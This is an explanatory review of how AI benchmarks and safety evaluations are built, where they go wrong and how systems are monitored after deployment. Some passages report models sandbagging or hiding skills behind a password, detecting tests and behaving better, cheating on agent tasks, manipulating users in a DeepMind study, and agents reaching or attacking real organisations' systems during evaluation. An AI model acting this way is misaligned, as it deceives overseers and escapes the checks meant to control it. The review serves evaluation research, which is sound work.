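Some of the review's percentages are much more reliable than others. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which is like Cohen's kappa but assumes that chance would spread the answers evenly over the categories. They agreed on whether a paper defined its phenomenon only 54 per cent of the time, a kappa of 0.07. Two people who each answered "yes" at random for 78 per cent of papers would agree about 66 per cent of the time. The true share of papers with a definition could therefore be well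 above or below the review's figure of 78.2 per cent.

Agreement was also poor on how realistic the tasks were (0.15) and on whether the authors had assessed their benchmark's validity (0.31), but better on comparisons with human performance (0.61). The review gives no agreement figure for the use of statistics, although coders can probably recognise an error bar more easily than they can judge whether a definition is good.

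The screening is another weak point. Bean and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini against human decisions on 50 papers and report an F1 score of 84 per cent, which combines the share of relevant papers that the model kept with the share of kept papers that were relevant. Only nine of the 50 papers were relevant, and the model kept eight of them. With so few relevant papers in the check, the share that the model finds overall could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The human reviewers could remove papers that the model had wrongly kept, but not restore those it had wrongly excluded. The missing papers would distort the percentages only if they differ from the rest.

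Restricting the sample to leading conferences probably makes the results look better than they would for the whole field, since these papers have passed peer review. It also excludes benchmarks that companies release themselves, including some of the most widely quoted.

### Why alignment benchmarks do badly on definitions

About 8 per cent of the benchmarks tested alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as people want. Bean and colleagues single out this category because its benchmarks often target properties with disputed definitions, such as "harmlessness".

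Whether an answer is harmful, unlike whether a sum is correct, depends on who receives it and who is judging. A parent tidying a cupboard needs to know which household cleaners produce a poisonous gas when mixed, but somebody else might misuse that information. Two benchmarks with "harmlessness" in their titles could rank the same two models in opposite orders if one rewards refusal and the other penalises it.

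*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 papers critical of benchmarks. It discusses a close study by Blodgett and colleagues of four benchmarks for fairness in language processing. All four had serious weaknesses in how they defined what they measured, and left terms such as "stereotype" unspecified.

Ren and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied device recalls) found that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks correlate closely with models' general capabilities, which is a problem of discriminant validity. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the team calls "safetywashing". A benchmark can still be useful despite this correlation, because a more knowledgeable model may say fewer false things. But if general capability explains nearly all the differences in scores,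 the benchmark measures little about safety that a general test would not.

### A three-point lead

Even a benchmark that measures the right property gives only an estimate, because another set of questions would have produced a slightly different score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of that chance variation, is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

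Suppose model A scores 80 per cent and model B scores 83 per cent on 500 questions, with standard errors of about 1.8 and 1.7 points. If the two samples of questions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. Two equally good models would differ by 3 points or more in over a fifth of such comparisons, so these scores do not establish that B is better. The benchmark would need about 1,300 questions for a 3-point gap between equally good models to be unlikely.

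Both models normally answer the same questions, so an analyst can compare their answers question by question. A question that both models get wrong lowers both scores but doesn't help show which model is better. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong do that, and the same two scores can come from very different numbers of these questions.

| | Models usually agree | Models often disagree |
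|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 340 |
| Only A right | 10 | 60 |
| Only B right | 25 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 75 | 25 |
| Standard error of B's 3-point lead | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |

When the models usually agree, B wins 25 of the 35 questions on which they differ, which would be unusual if they were equally good. When they often disagree, B wins 75 of 135, which could easily be luck. This calculation requires both models' results on each question, which a published table of averages does not contain.

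Two further sources of error make the real uncertainty larger. If a benchmark asks ten questions about each of 50 passages, a model that misunderstands one passage may lose ten marks at once, so the 500 questions provide less information than 500 unrelated ones would. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently when it answers the same questions again. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend in *BetterBench* that benchmark developers run each model several times and report the spread. The developers of 14 of the 24 benchmarks they examined had neither done this nor reported any uncertainty or statistical significance. The other 42 per cent had done at least one of these, far more than the 16.0 per cent found by Bean and colleagues. The two figures are not fully comparable, because *BetterBench* covers a small number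 of mostly well-known benchmarks and gives credit for repeat runs.

### When the answer key is wrong

Faulty questions matter more as models improve. Suppose 25 of a benchmark's 500 stored answers are wrong, and every model loses those marks. Those errors account for an eighth of the 200 failures of a model that scores 60 per cent, but half of the 50 failures of a model that scores 90 per cent. In 2026, two organisations checked three prominent benchmarks and found far more faults than in this example.

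SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. For each problem, the model receives an open-source project's code and a report of a fault in it, then writes a repair. The repair passes or fails hidden tests taken from the original programmers' repair. OpenAI made this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older set and keeping 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers rechecked 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4 per cent).

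- In 49 problems, the tests were too strict and rejected correct repairs. One required a function named "get_annotation", although the report never mentioned that name.
- In 26, the tests also checked for things the report had not requested. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The true share may be higher, because the engineers did not recheck the other 362, where tests that accept bad repairs would be most likely to go unnoticed. If no model could solve the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, and the best model had already reached 80.9 per cent.

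OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's subsequent audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4 per cent of all tasks), while human engineers, five to a task, identified 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

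The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70 per cent, so the leading model must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers found this fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1 per cent. In other cases a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or found the answer somewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

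OpenAI has an interest in these results, since a developer whose models fail a test benefits if the test is found to be faulty. But it also reported faults that had raised its own models' scores, and it published examples that outsiders can check.

Mathematics benchmarks can contain many errors, even though their problems have definite answers. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The final figure was 42 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a new version, released on 12 June, for which Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

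Expert review had not prevented these errors, and fewer people can check the answers to harder questions. Better models now help find the mistakes. For example, OpenAI's automatic filter could examine many failed attempts at one task for a shared cause, which would have been very slow to do by hand.

### Answers the model has already seen

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers appeared in a model's training data, whether or not anyone intended it. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score will overstate how well it handles new problems.

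Researchers can detect contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data end. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy problems added later.

Another way to check whether a model saw a benchmark's problems in training is to question it about them. For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some of the problems. Such recall helps explain how GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the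 problem description did not clearly request, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes.

Benchmark makers can reduce the risk by keeping some questions private, writing new ones regularly, or adding a unique string of characters to the files so that model developers can filter them out of training data. The string works only if developers use it. Keeping questions private requires trusting whoever holds them. OpenAI, whose models are among those tested, paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

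Benchmark scores can become inflated over time even when the questions are kept secret. Bean and colleagues explain that developers who keep trying to improve on one popular benchmark end up choosing methods that suit its particular questions. The benchmark then works like tuning data, and its score overstates performance on anything else.

### Other reviews of benchmark quality

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on 46 good practices, from involving experts in the design to giving users a way to report errors. They gave each practice between 0 and 15 points and considered an average of 10 reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design but only 6.2 for implementation, which includes whether outsiders can run the code. For 17 of the benchmarks, the developers provided no easy way to reproduce their published results, and for four more they provided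 only a partial way.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, had the lowest overall score, 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Developers had reported results on both side by side without mentioning this difference. GPQA's higher score does not show that it measures scientific ability better, because a benchmark can be well documented and still measure the wrong thing. The assessment did not cover this question, known as construct validity, which would have required specialists in each subject.

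The scores that companies publish have the same weakness. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5 per cent of cases, the record lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test, such as the wording of the instructions. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold in about half the cases. The team gathered the records automatically from public databases, so it may have missed settings that a developer described only in a technical report. This limitation is less likely to explain the disagreements between organisations.

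Eriksson and colleagues cover the widest range of criticism, including commercial pressure and the narrow focus on English text. One study they describe compared benchmarks for medical AI with clinicians' stated needs. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and none covered the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently. But the reviewers gathered critical papers by starting from well-cited ones and following the citations, so their review is useful for identifying problems with benchmarks but can't show how common those problems are.

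### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks remain popular because a developer can run one after every change to a model, at little cost, and find out within hours if the change has made the model worse. Trials with patients are too slow and expensive for that. It is also much easier to compare two models that answered the same questions than two trials run in different hospitals.

Defenders of benchmarks can also argue that a flawed benchmark may still rank models correctly. A wrong answer key lowers every model's score but can leave their order unchanged. This seems to have happened with FrontierMath. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a second-hand summary of Epoch's announcements, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

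A benchmark's ranking of models becomes unreliable when a fault helps some models more than others. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen the SWE-bench problems in training were more likely to pass the faulty tests, because they knew the unstated requirements. The ranking then partly reflects how much of the benchmark each model had seen. Even a fair ranking does not show whether the best model is good enough for a particular use. If a hospital can tolerate at most one wrong dose in 10,000, it needs to know each model's error rate, not just which model makes fewer mistakes.

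In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) sensibly propose using benchmarks to measure how often a system answers accurately, or how fast. To find out whether a summary is useful to its reader, or whether an assistant improves someone's work, researchers have to test the system in use, as in the medical trials. A company choosing a coding assistant could use public scores to rule out the weakest candidates. It could then have the rest repair a few hundred faults from its own private software, ask its engineers to review the repairs, and compare the models fault by fault.

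## Safety tests of general-purpose models and agents before release

Developers of a general-purpose model do not know what millions of people will ask it to do, so they cannot test it in every setting. Instead, they start from the harms they fear and look for measurable signs of them. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that might help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Testers can look for signs of this by using biology benchmarks to check whether the model gives technically sound instructions, and by measuring how much time it saves someone planning an attack.

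### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies safety tests by the property they measure. Grey and Segerie call it a systematic review, but it also serves as a textbook chapter. The classification is its most useful part, and the first three rows of the table come from it.

| Type of test | What testers want to know |
|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do when testers get the best out of it |
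| Propensity | What the model tends to do when it could act in several ways |
| Control | Whether the safeguards hold if the model works against them |
| Human uplift | How much better people do a risky task with the model's help |

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the US think tank CSIS, notes that one model may obediently help a malicious user, while another may break rules while trying to be helpful. A capability test could reveal the first danger, but only a propensity test would reveal the rule-breaking.

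It is hard to measure a propensity, such as honesty, without also measuring a capability, such as knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 per cent of a set of questions and reports what it knows 95 per cent of the time, so it gives true answers to 57 per cent of the questions. A later model knows 90 per cent of the answers but reports what it knows only 80 per cent of the time, so it gives true answers to 72 per cent. A test of truthfulness would rank the later model higher even though it is less honest.

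In a control test, the testers assume the model is an adversary. They might have it try to read data it has no permission to see, or keep running after an emergency shutdown. If the model fails to do so, they need to know why. A physical barrier or a good monitor may also stop the next model, but if this one failed because it lacked the skill, a more capable model may succeed.

Human-uplift studies are usually controlled trials in which one group attempts a task with the AI system and another attempts it without, according to *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These studies come closest to measuring the harm itself, but small ones can easily miss a real effect. If, for example, 10 of 40 people succeed with the model and 5 of 40 succeed without it, the difference is 12.5 percentage points, with a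 95 per cent confidence interval from about −4 to +29. A developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift", although the model may have doubled the success rate.

Testers can use red teaming for any of these purposes. People or other models search for inputs that make the system misbehave. Like a program searching for crashes in a driving simulator, a red team finds failures but does not measure how common they are. Schwartz and colleagues therefore pair red teaming with field testing, which shows how often the failures occur in regular use.

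Some failures, including some kinds of manipulation, appear only over a long conversation, so a test with one question and one answer cannot measure them. In a Google DeepMind test described by Grey and Segerie, people chatted with a model that supposedly helped them learn about interesting topics. The researchers had secretly instructed it to get them to do something else, such as click a suspicious link or give away email addresses.

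### Getting the model's best effort

A test of dangerous capabilities should give an upper limit on what a malicious user could do with the model. If the testers try less hard than such a user would, the limit will be too low. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Testers can do this by asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving the model tools such as a web browser, or generating many answers and keeping the best.

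METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, combines several of these methods in a loop. One part of its program writes a prompt, and another has the model generate several possible answers. The program then picks the most promising answer, carries it out and uses the result to write the next prompt. If the model's code crashes, for instance, the next prompt can include an instruction to fix the error.

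Testing with prompts alone can still miss much of what a model can do. Grey and Segerie describe an experiment in which Greenblatt and Roger trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models seemed to lack the ability, but further training on just a few examples of good performance could recover over 90 per cent of the hidden ability. Several developers now include this kind of further training in their safety tests.

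The experiment is encouraging for testers, but Greenblatt and Roger knew which ability they had hidden. A tester needs some examples of the behaviour to train on, and may have none for a skill nobody suspects. Further training also does not show what a model could do with tools it has not been given.

Thorough tests also take a long time. One team needed more than 568 hours of human work, or about 81 hours per task, to compare AI agents with people on seven tasks in AI research, not counting the time spent designing the tasks. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) warned that policymakers and companies overestimated how many good safety tests existed and underestimated how long new ones take to develop. Apollo builds such tests, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the hours spent on the seven tasks support it.

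### Eight steps in a row

An agent has to get many steps right, so a small failure rate per step can become a large one for the task. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, eight steps in a row succeed only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). For the agent to complete all eight steps 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.4 per cent of the time.

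Failures are rarely independent. In the extreme case, where the agent either understands a task and gets every step right or misunderstands it and gets every step wrong, it would complete 90 per cent of tasks. Dependence helps the agent because it needs every step to be right, whereas it hurt the aircraft's sign detector, which needed only some of its twelve images to be right. An agent can also notice and repair its mistakes. If it repaired half of them, its success rate over eight steps would rise from 43 to 66 per cent. Testers cannot calculate how often an agent will complete a task from tests of single steps, so they have to run whole tasks.

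The success rate that matters also depends on who is using the agent, so an agent can be too unreliable to be useful and still be capable enough to be dangerous. Suppose each attempt independently has a 50 per cent chance of success. A criminal who can try ten times and needs only one success will get it 99.9 per cent of the time, while a hospital that needs ten correct results in a row will get them 0.1 per cent of the time.

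METR measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has the agent attempt the tasks, and fits a curve relating success to task length. METR originally estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, and 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take 27 minutes. METR has since revised its tasks and estimates, so figures from different versions are not directly comparable.

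If Opus 4.5 were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80 per cent length would be about 93 minutes (289 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), not 27. It must have failed at a fair number of short tasks while completing some long ones, so the time a person needs is only a rough guide to how difficult a task will be for an agent. If the fitted curve is accurate for very short tasks, the agent would reach 95 per cent success only on tasks of about two minutes. A fitted curve is least reliable at its ends, but a hospital or a bank would need its estimates for high success rates.

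Cheating can make such measurements almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR gave three estimates of the 50 per cent length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. Counting these attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have done the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes treats cheating as equivalent to doing the work. Grey and Segerie mention an earlier agent, built on OpenAI's o1, that cheated on a research task, so the run did not show whether it could have solved the task. Even when cheating spoils the measurement of a model's capabilities, it is evidence of the model's propensities.

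A correct-looking result can also hide mistakes in earlier steps. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a way to validate agents for drug development, based partly on interviews with 18 experts. They describe an agent that ranks hospitals as sites for a clinical trial. One component correctly reads the trial's requirements, and another correctly finds how many patients each hospital previously recruited. But the agent fails to pass on how much room each hospital has now, so the ranking is misleading. Burugupalli and colleagues want testers to judge the whole sequence of actions, including which sources the agent used and when it asked a person to decide.

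### Which harms the tests cover

Published safety tests concentrate on text and a few types of harm. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. Only four tested audio output and none tested video, although systems that produced convincing speech and music already existed. Very few covered malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, or damage to the economy and the environment.

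Even a category with many tests can have large gaps. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of toxic output and unfair representation, but 23 per cent of these measured bias through links between an occupation and one of two genders. This approach came partly from Winogender and WinoBias, two benchmarks that researchers designed to study how language models work out whom a pronoun refers to. Others reused them as general tests of bias, for which they are much too narrow, because a model could pass them and still discriminate by age, religion or disability.

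Testers can convert some output into text and use existing tests, but the conversion loses information. A transcript of a spoken sentence may not show that it was sarcastic, or that the voice imitated a real person. Parts that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. Rauh and colleagues give the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people.

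Most of the tests also examine the model without its users. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes three layers of testing: the system's own outputs, people's interactions with it, and its effects on society. In a count published by Google DeepMind (2023), 85.6 per cent of evaluations covered the system's outputs (which the company calls "capability"), 9.1 per cent human interaction and 5.3 per cent wider effects. "Capability" is broader here than in Grey and Segerie's classification, because it includes tests of whether a model's answers are offensive.

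These counts are limited because Rauh and colleagues searched only for publications in English and could not include tests that companies kept private. The number of tests is also a poor measure of coverage, since one good study of how people use a chatbot may reveal more than twenty lists of questions. The figures for audio and video are probably out of date, but a newer review suggests that testing is still narrow.

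In that review, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 safety benchmarks. (They are not the team that studied radiology algorithms.)

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only known risks in predetermined ways | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 | 79% |
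| Tests single exchanges, not conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 | 38% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

Of the 40 benchmarks that went beyond known risks, 33 tested for new forms of a risk that researchers already understood, such as new wordings that get past a model's refusals. Five tested for problems familiar from other research, such as distribution shift, and two tested for behaviour that nobody had predicted. The last figure is bound to be low because nobody can write a specific test for a failure they have not imagined, but open-ended methods can help. One of those two benchmarks used tests written by a language model, and the other had several models interact.

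Safety tests are particularly weak at covering conversations. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites reviews by Röttger and others, which found that most safety evaluations examine single responses to prompts written by researchers. The few tests with longer conversations mostly involve someone attacking the model. They do not measure how a chatbot affects an ordinary user who asks it for advice every evening for a year.

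### The same score, a hundred times the risk

A pass-or-fail rate counts all failures equally, whereas safety engineers usually consider both how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. If a benchmark has 100 prompts about a danger that comes up in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations and 100 about one that comes up in 1 of every 100,000, a failure on either kind of prompt changes the rate by the same amount, even though the first danger comes up 100 times as often.

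| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the common danger | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Failures on the rare danger | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Benchmark failure rate | 5% | 5% |
| Expected failures per million conversations | 100 | 1 |

Models A and B have the same score, but A will fail a hundred times as often in use. B could still be more dangerous if its rarer failure might kill thousands of people. Yu and colleagues made a similar calculation and found that models with similar scores could differ about tenfold in their risk in use. Of the 36 benchmarks that distinguished levels of severity, only 14 gave a principled reason for their scale, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

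They also looked closely at AIR 2024, one of the better benchmarks, which takes its list of risks from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. A language model judges the answers, and its judgements agreed well with people's (kappa = 0.86). But AIR 2024 reported refusal rates, such as 89 per cent, without confidence intervals, and every test was a single exchange. The most comprehensive of three earlier benchmarks covered only 71 per cent of the detailed risks on the list, so a model could have passed it without being tested on many risks that regulators care about.

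### What developers disclose

A test is more convincing if outsiders can repeat it, but Reuel and colleagues' database of published scores showed that this is rarely possible. They also compared developers' records with those of outside testers for 180 combinations of model and benchmark on which both had reported results. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6 per cent of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, and the developers' contained none.

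The records for agents were even worse, as every result on an agent benchmark lacked the fields for the evaluation plan and its limits. An agent that can keep retrying for a day may solve tasks that it would fail in ten minutes, so readers cannot tell how capable it is without knowing the limits.

Developers were the only source for 15.1 per cent of the results on agent benchmarks and 0.8 per cent of the results on safety benchmarks. The database contains only published results, so both figures leave out any safety test whose bad result a developer kept private. The low figure for safety is therefore less reassuring than it seems, even though it means that outsiders publish most of those scores.

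### Why passing is weak evidence

Even a well-reported test that finds no failures gives little evidence about rare ones. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 conversations, the formula used for road deaths shows that its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would produce 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, so it does not apply if red-teamers chose the hardest cases.

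More tests of the same kind would narrow that range, but they do not help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. If a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real cases but detects nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, testers will measure a rate of 0.5 per cent. Running ten times as many tests would narrow the margin of error around that figure without bringing it closer to the true rate.

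Grey and Segerie list this ability, which they call situational awareness, among the dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. They also cite Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions, as an example of how a company might deceive its auditors. An AI model could mislead auditors without anyone at the company intending it. A model may also perform below its real ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The password experiment shows that a model can hide a skill when trained to, but not how often models do so without such training.

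Testers could look for this behaviour with a version of metamorphic testing, giving the model the same task once in an obviously artificial form and once disguised as real work. A difference in behaviour would be a warning sign, but identical behaviour would be less informative because the model might have recognised both versions as tests. A pedestrian detector can similarly pass a metamorphic test by missing the same person in both the bright and the dark photograph.

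Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by using real conversations, as Yu and colleagues recommend, although this raises privacy problems. They can also examine the model's internal calculations for signs that it is treating a task as a test. Grey and Segerie consider such techniques promising but still under development, and nearly all current tests measure only behaviour.

### Validating the test itself

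Testing what an agent can do requires giving it tools, which can cause real damage if the test environment is faulty. In 2026, agents under evaluation reached the systems of real organisations, in several cases because the testers had misconfigured the environment. In one incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS describes this as an early example of dangerous capabilities and loss of control making each other worse.

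A faulty test environment also distorts the results. An agent with unintended internet access may find the answers online and seem more capable than it is. An agent that lacks a tool it was supposed to have will seem less capable than it is, which is the worse error in a test of dangerous abilities.

Engineers therefore need to validate the environment itself before an agent runs in it. Burugupalli and colleagues distinguish the actions an agent is meant to take from those it could plausibly reach if a safeguard failed, given its tools, passwords and network connections. They argue that the agent's risk should be judged by the wider set. For a test environment, this means looking for every way out, as an attacker would. Engineers can run a harmless program that tries to contact an outside computer through each one, and check that the barrier stops it and that the monitors raise an alarm.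 They need to repeat the test because a later change to the settings may reopen a route.

### Layered evidence and safety cases

Developers can reply that they do not rely on any single test. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), Google DeepMind staff say that they try to foresee possible harms and also monitor real incidents, and they admit that large gaps remain in the available tests. The experts Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed also wanted several kinds of evidence, such as comparisons with past decisions, human review and continued monitoring. They thought the amount of evidence should depend on how independently the agent acts, whether its actions can be undone, and how much those actions could affect patients.

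Combining tests is sensible, but how much it helps depends on whether the tests fail for different reasons. If three tests each miss 10 per cent of dangerous models and their misses are independent, only 0.1 per cent of dangerous models will pass all three. But 10 per cent will pass if the tests all miss the same models because those models can recognise tests. A red team, a benchmark and a propensity test may all share this weakness. An uplift study adds more because it measures what people achieve with the model, although a model that withheld its help during the study could pass that too.

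A safety case makes such weaknesses easier to find, because the developer has to write down how the evidence supports the conclusion. Lee and colleagues divide safety cases for AI into claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim that its model cannot break into a well-defended company network. The argument could be that a model able to do this could also break into a simpler practice network. The evidence would be that the model failed to break into the practice network in tests.

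Once the reasoning is written down, a critic can challenge each part. The evidence depends on how well the testers elicited the model's abilities, so the critic would ask whether they trained the model further and gave it good tools. The argument also depends on the assumption that tasks that are easier for people are easier for a model, which METR's measurements give some reason to doubt. The claim may stop being true when a user connects the model to a new tool.

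Safety cases come from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers design a system to a specification, analyse its hazards and then rarely change it. Lee and colleagues explain that this approach suits AI badly because a change in a model's instructions can bring out behaviour that earlier tests did not show. A company that builds a product on another firm's model also may not control when that model is updated, so its customers may not be using the system it assessed. Lee and colleagues propose linking each claim in a safety case to current test results, so that the case changes with the system.

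They also suggest that government bodies or accredited outsiders should check safety cases and that a registry should store the approved versions. Independent checks would address a conflict of interest, because a developer that writes its own case has an incentive to choose favourable evidence. An outside assessor would need to see the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

Both approaches are still largely proposals. Lee and colleagues illustrate theirs with an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. Burugupalli and colleagues, most of whom work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or the research company IQVIA, applied theirs to four tasks in drug development. These examples show that people can follow the procedures, but not that the procedures catch unsafe systems. Burugupalli and colleagues say the next step is to find out whether different assessors and organisations get the same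 results. A stricter trial would give several assessors complete safety cases for systems with known faults, some deliberately planted, and count how many they found.

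## Checking the system after deployment

Tests before release cover one version of a system, used in a particular way on cases from a particular period. The system, its use and the cases can all change, so developers and users have to keep checking the system for as long as it runs.

### Why earlier results expire

*Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning* (2026), a law article, separates changes in the context around an AI system from changes in the AI itself.

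The context can change in two ways. Data drift is a change in the inputs a model receives. A hospital laboratory might buy an analyser that reads 10 per cent higher than the old one, so the model gets different numbers for the same blood. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. If a new treatment halves the deaths from a disease, patients with the same readings as before have half the risk of dying, and a model trained on older records will overestimate that risk.

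*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of medical AI after its development. One study traced harmful changes in hospital data to causes including new laboratory tests, patients' ages and the COVID-19 period. Another linked differences in false alarms to the make of scanner. But performance does not always decline, as a third study found it stable in a changing hospital.

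*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), an earlier review by the same team, found that researchers report worsening calibration over time more often than worsening discrimination. A hospital that tracks only a model's AUC, which measures discrimination, could therefore miss a decline in calibration.

An AI system changes whenever its developer retrains a model or a supplier sends an update. People may also find new uses for it. For example, doctors may use a model tested on adults for a 15-year-old patient.

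### Five safeguards

Myllyaho and colleagues found five kinds of safeguard in the 14 papers that reported continuous validation. The car whose camera feed stalled once in a hundred runs can illustrate most of them.

A failure monitor checks for signs that something has gone wrong. In the car, it could raise an alarm whenever no new image arrives for a fifth of a second. It would not detect a muddy lens if the images still arrived on time. Other monitors raise an alarm when a model's confidence score is low, but they miss mistakes made with high confidence. A more sensitive monitor catches more failures but also raises more false alarms, which people learn to ignore.

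A safety channel is a simpler backup that takes control when a monitor raises an alarm or the main system leaves its safe range. The car's backup might brake gently and stop in its lane without using the camera. A safety channel fails if the alarm never comes, if switching to the backup takes too long, or if the backup's action is dangerous, such as stopping on a level crossing.

Redundancy means having a second copy of a component that takes over when the first stops working. If each of two cameras stalls in 1 run in 100, and the stalls are independent, both stall in 1 run in 10,000. The second camera doesn't help if the stalls come from a fault in software that both cameras share.

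In voting, several components perform the same task and the system uses the majority's output. If three detectors each missed 10 per cent of pedestrians and their misses were independent, a majority vote would miss only 2.8 per cent. But models trained on the same data share many of their mistakes, as the copies of ResNet-50 did, so even a unanimous vote can be wrong.

Input restrictions reject cases outside the conditions the team has tested, such as a child's record sent to a model for adults. They are less effective at catching odd combinations of ordinary values. A height of 190 centimetres and a weight of 40 kilograms are each possible, but together they probably mean a typing error. Output restrictions block or limit answers outside a permitted range. A dose cap of 10 milligrams stops a program from recommending 50, but not from recommending 8 to a patient who needs 2.

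Some safeguards inform people, while others act automatically. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, describes a monitor for software that detects bleeding in the brain. Five other models examine the same scan, and the radiologist uses their agreement with the main model to judge how far to trust its answer. This resembles voting, except that the radiologist makes the decision. Warnings help only if people have time to respond and do so, and the Kenyan clinical officers fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed. A car with half a second to brake needs a safeguard that acts by itself, but that action is useful only if it is safer than carrying on.

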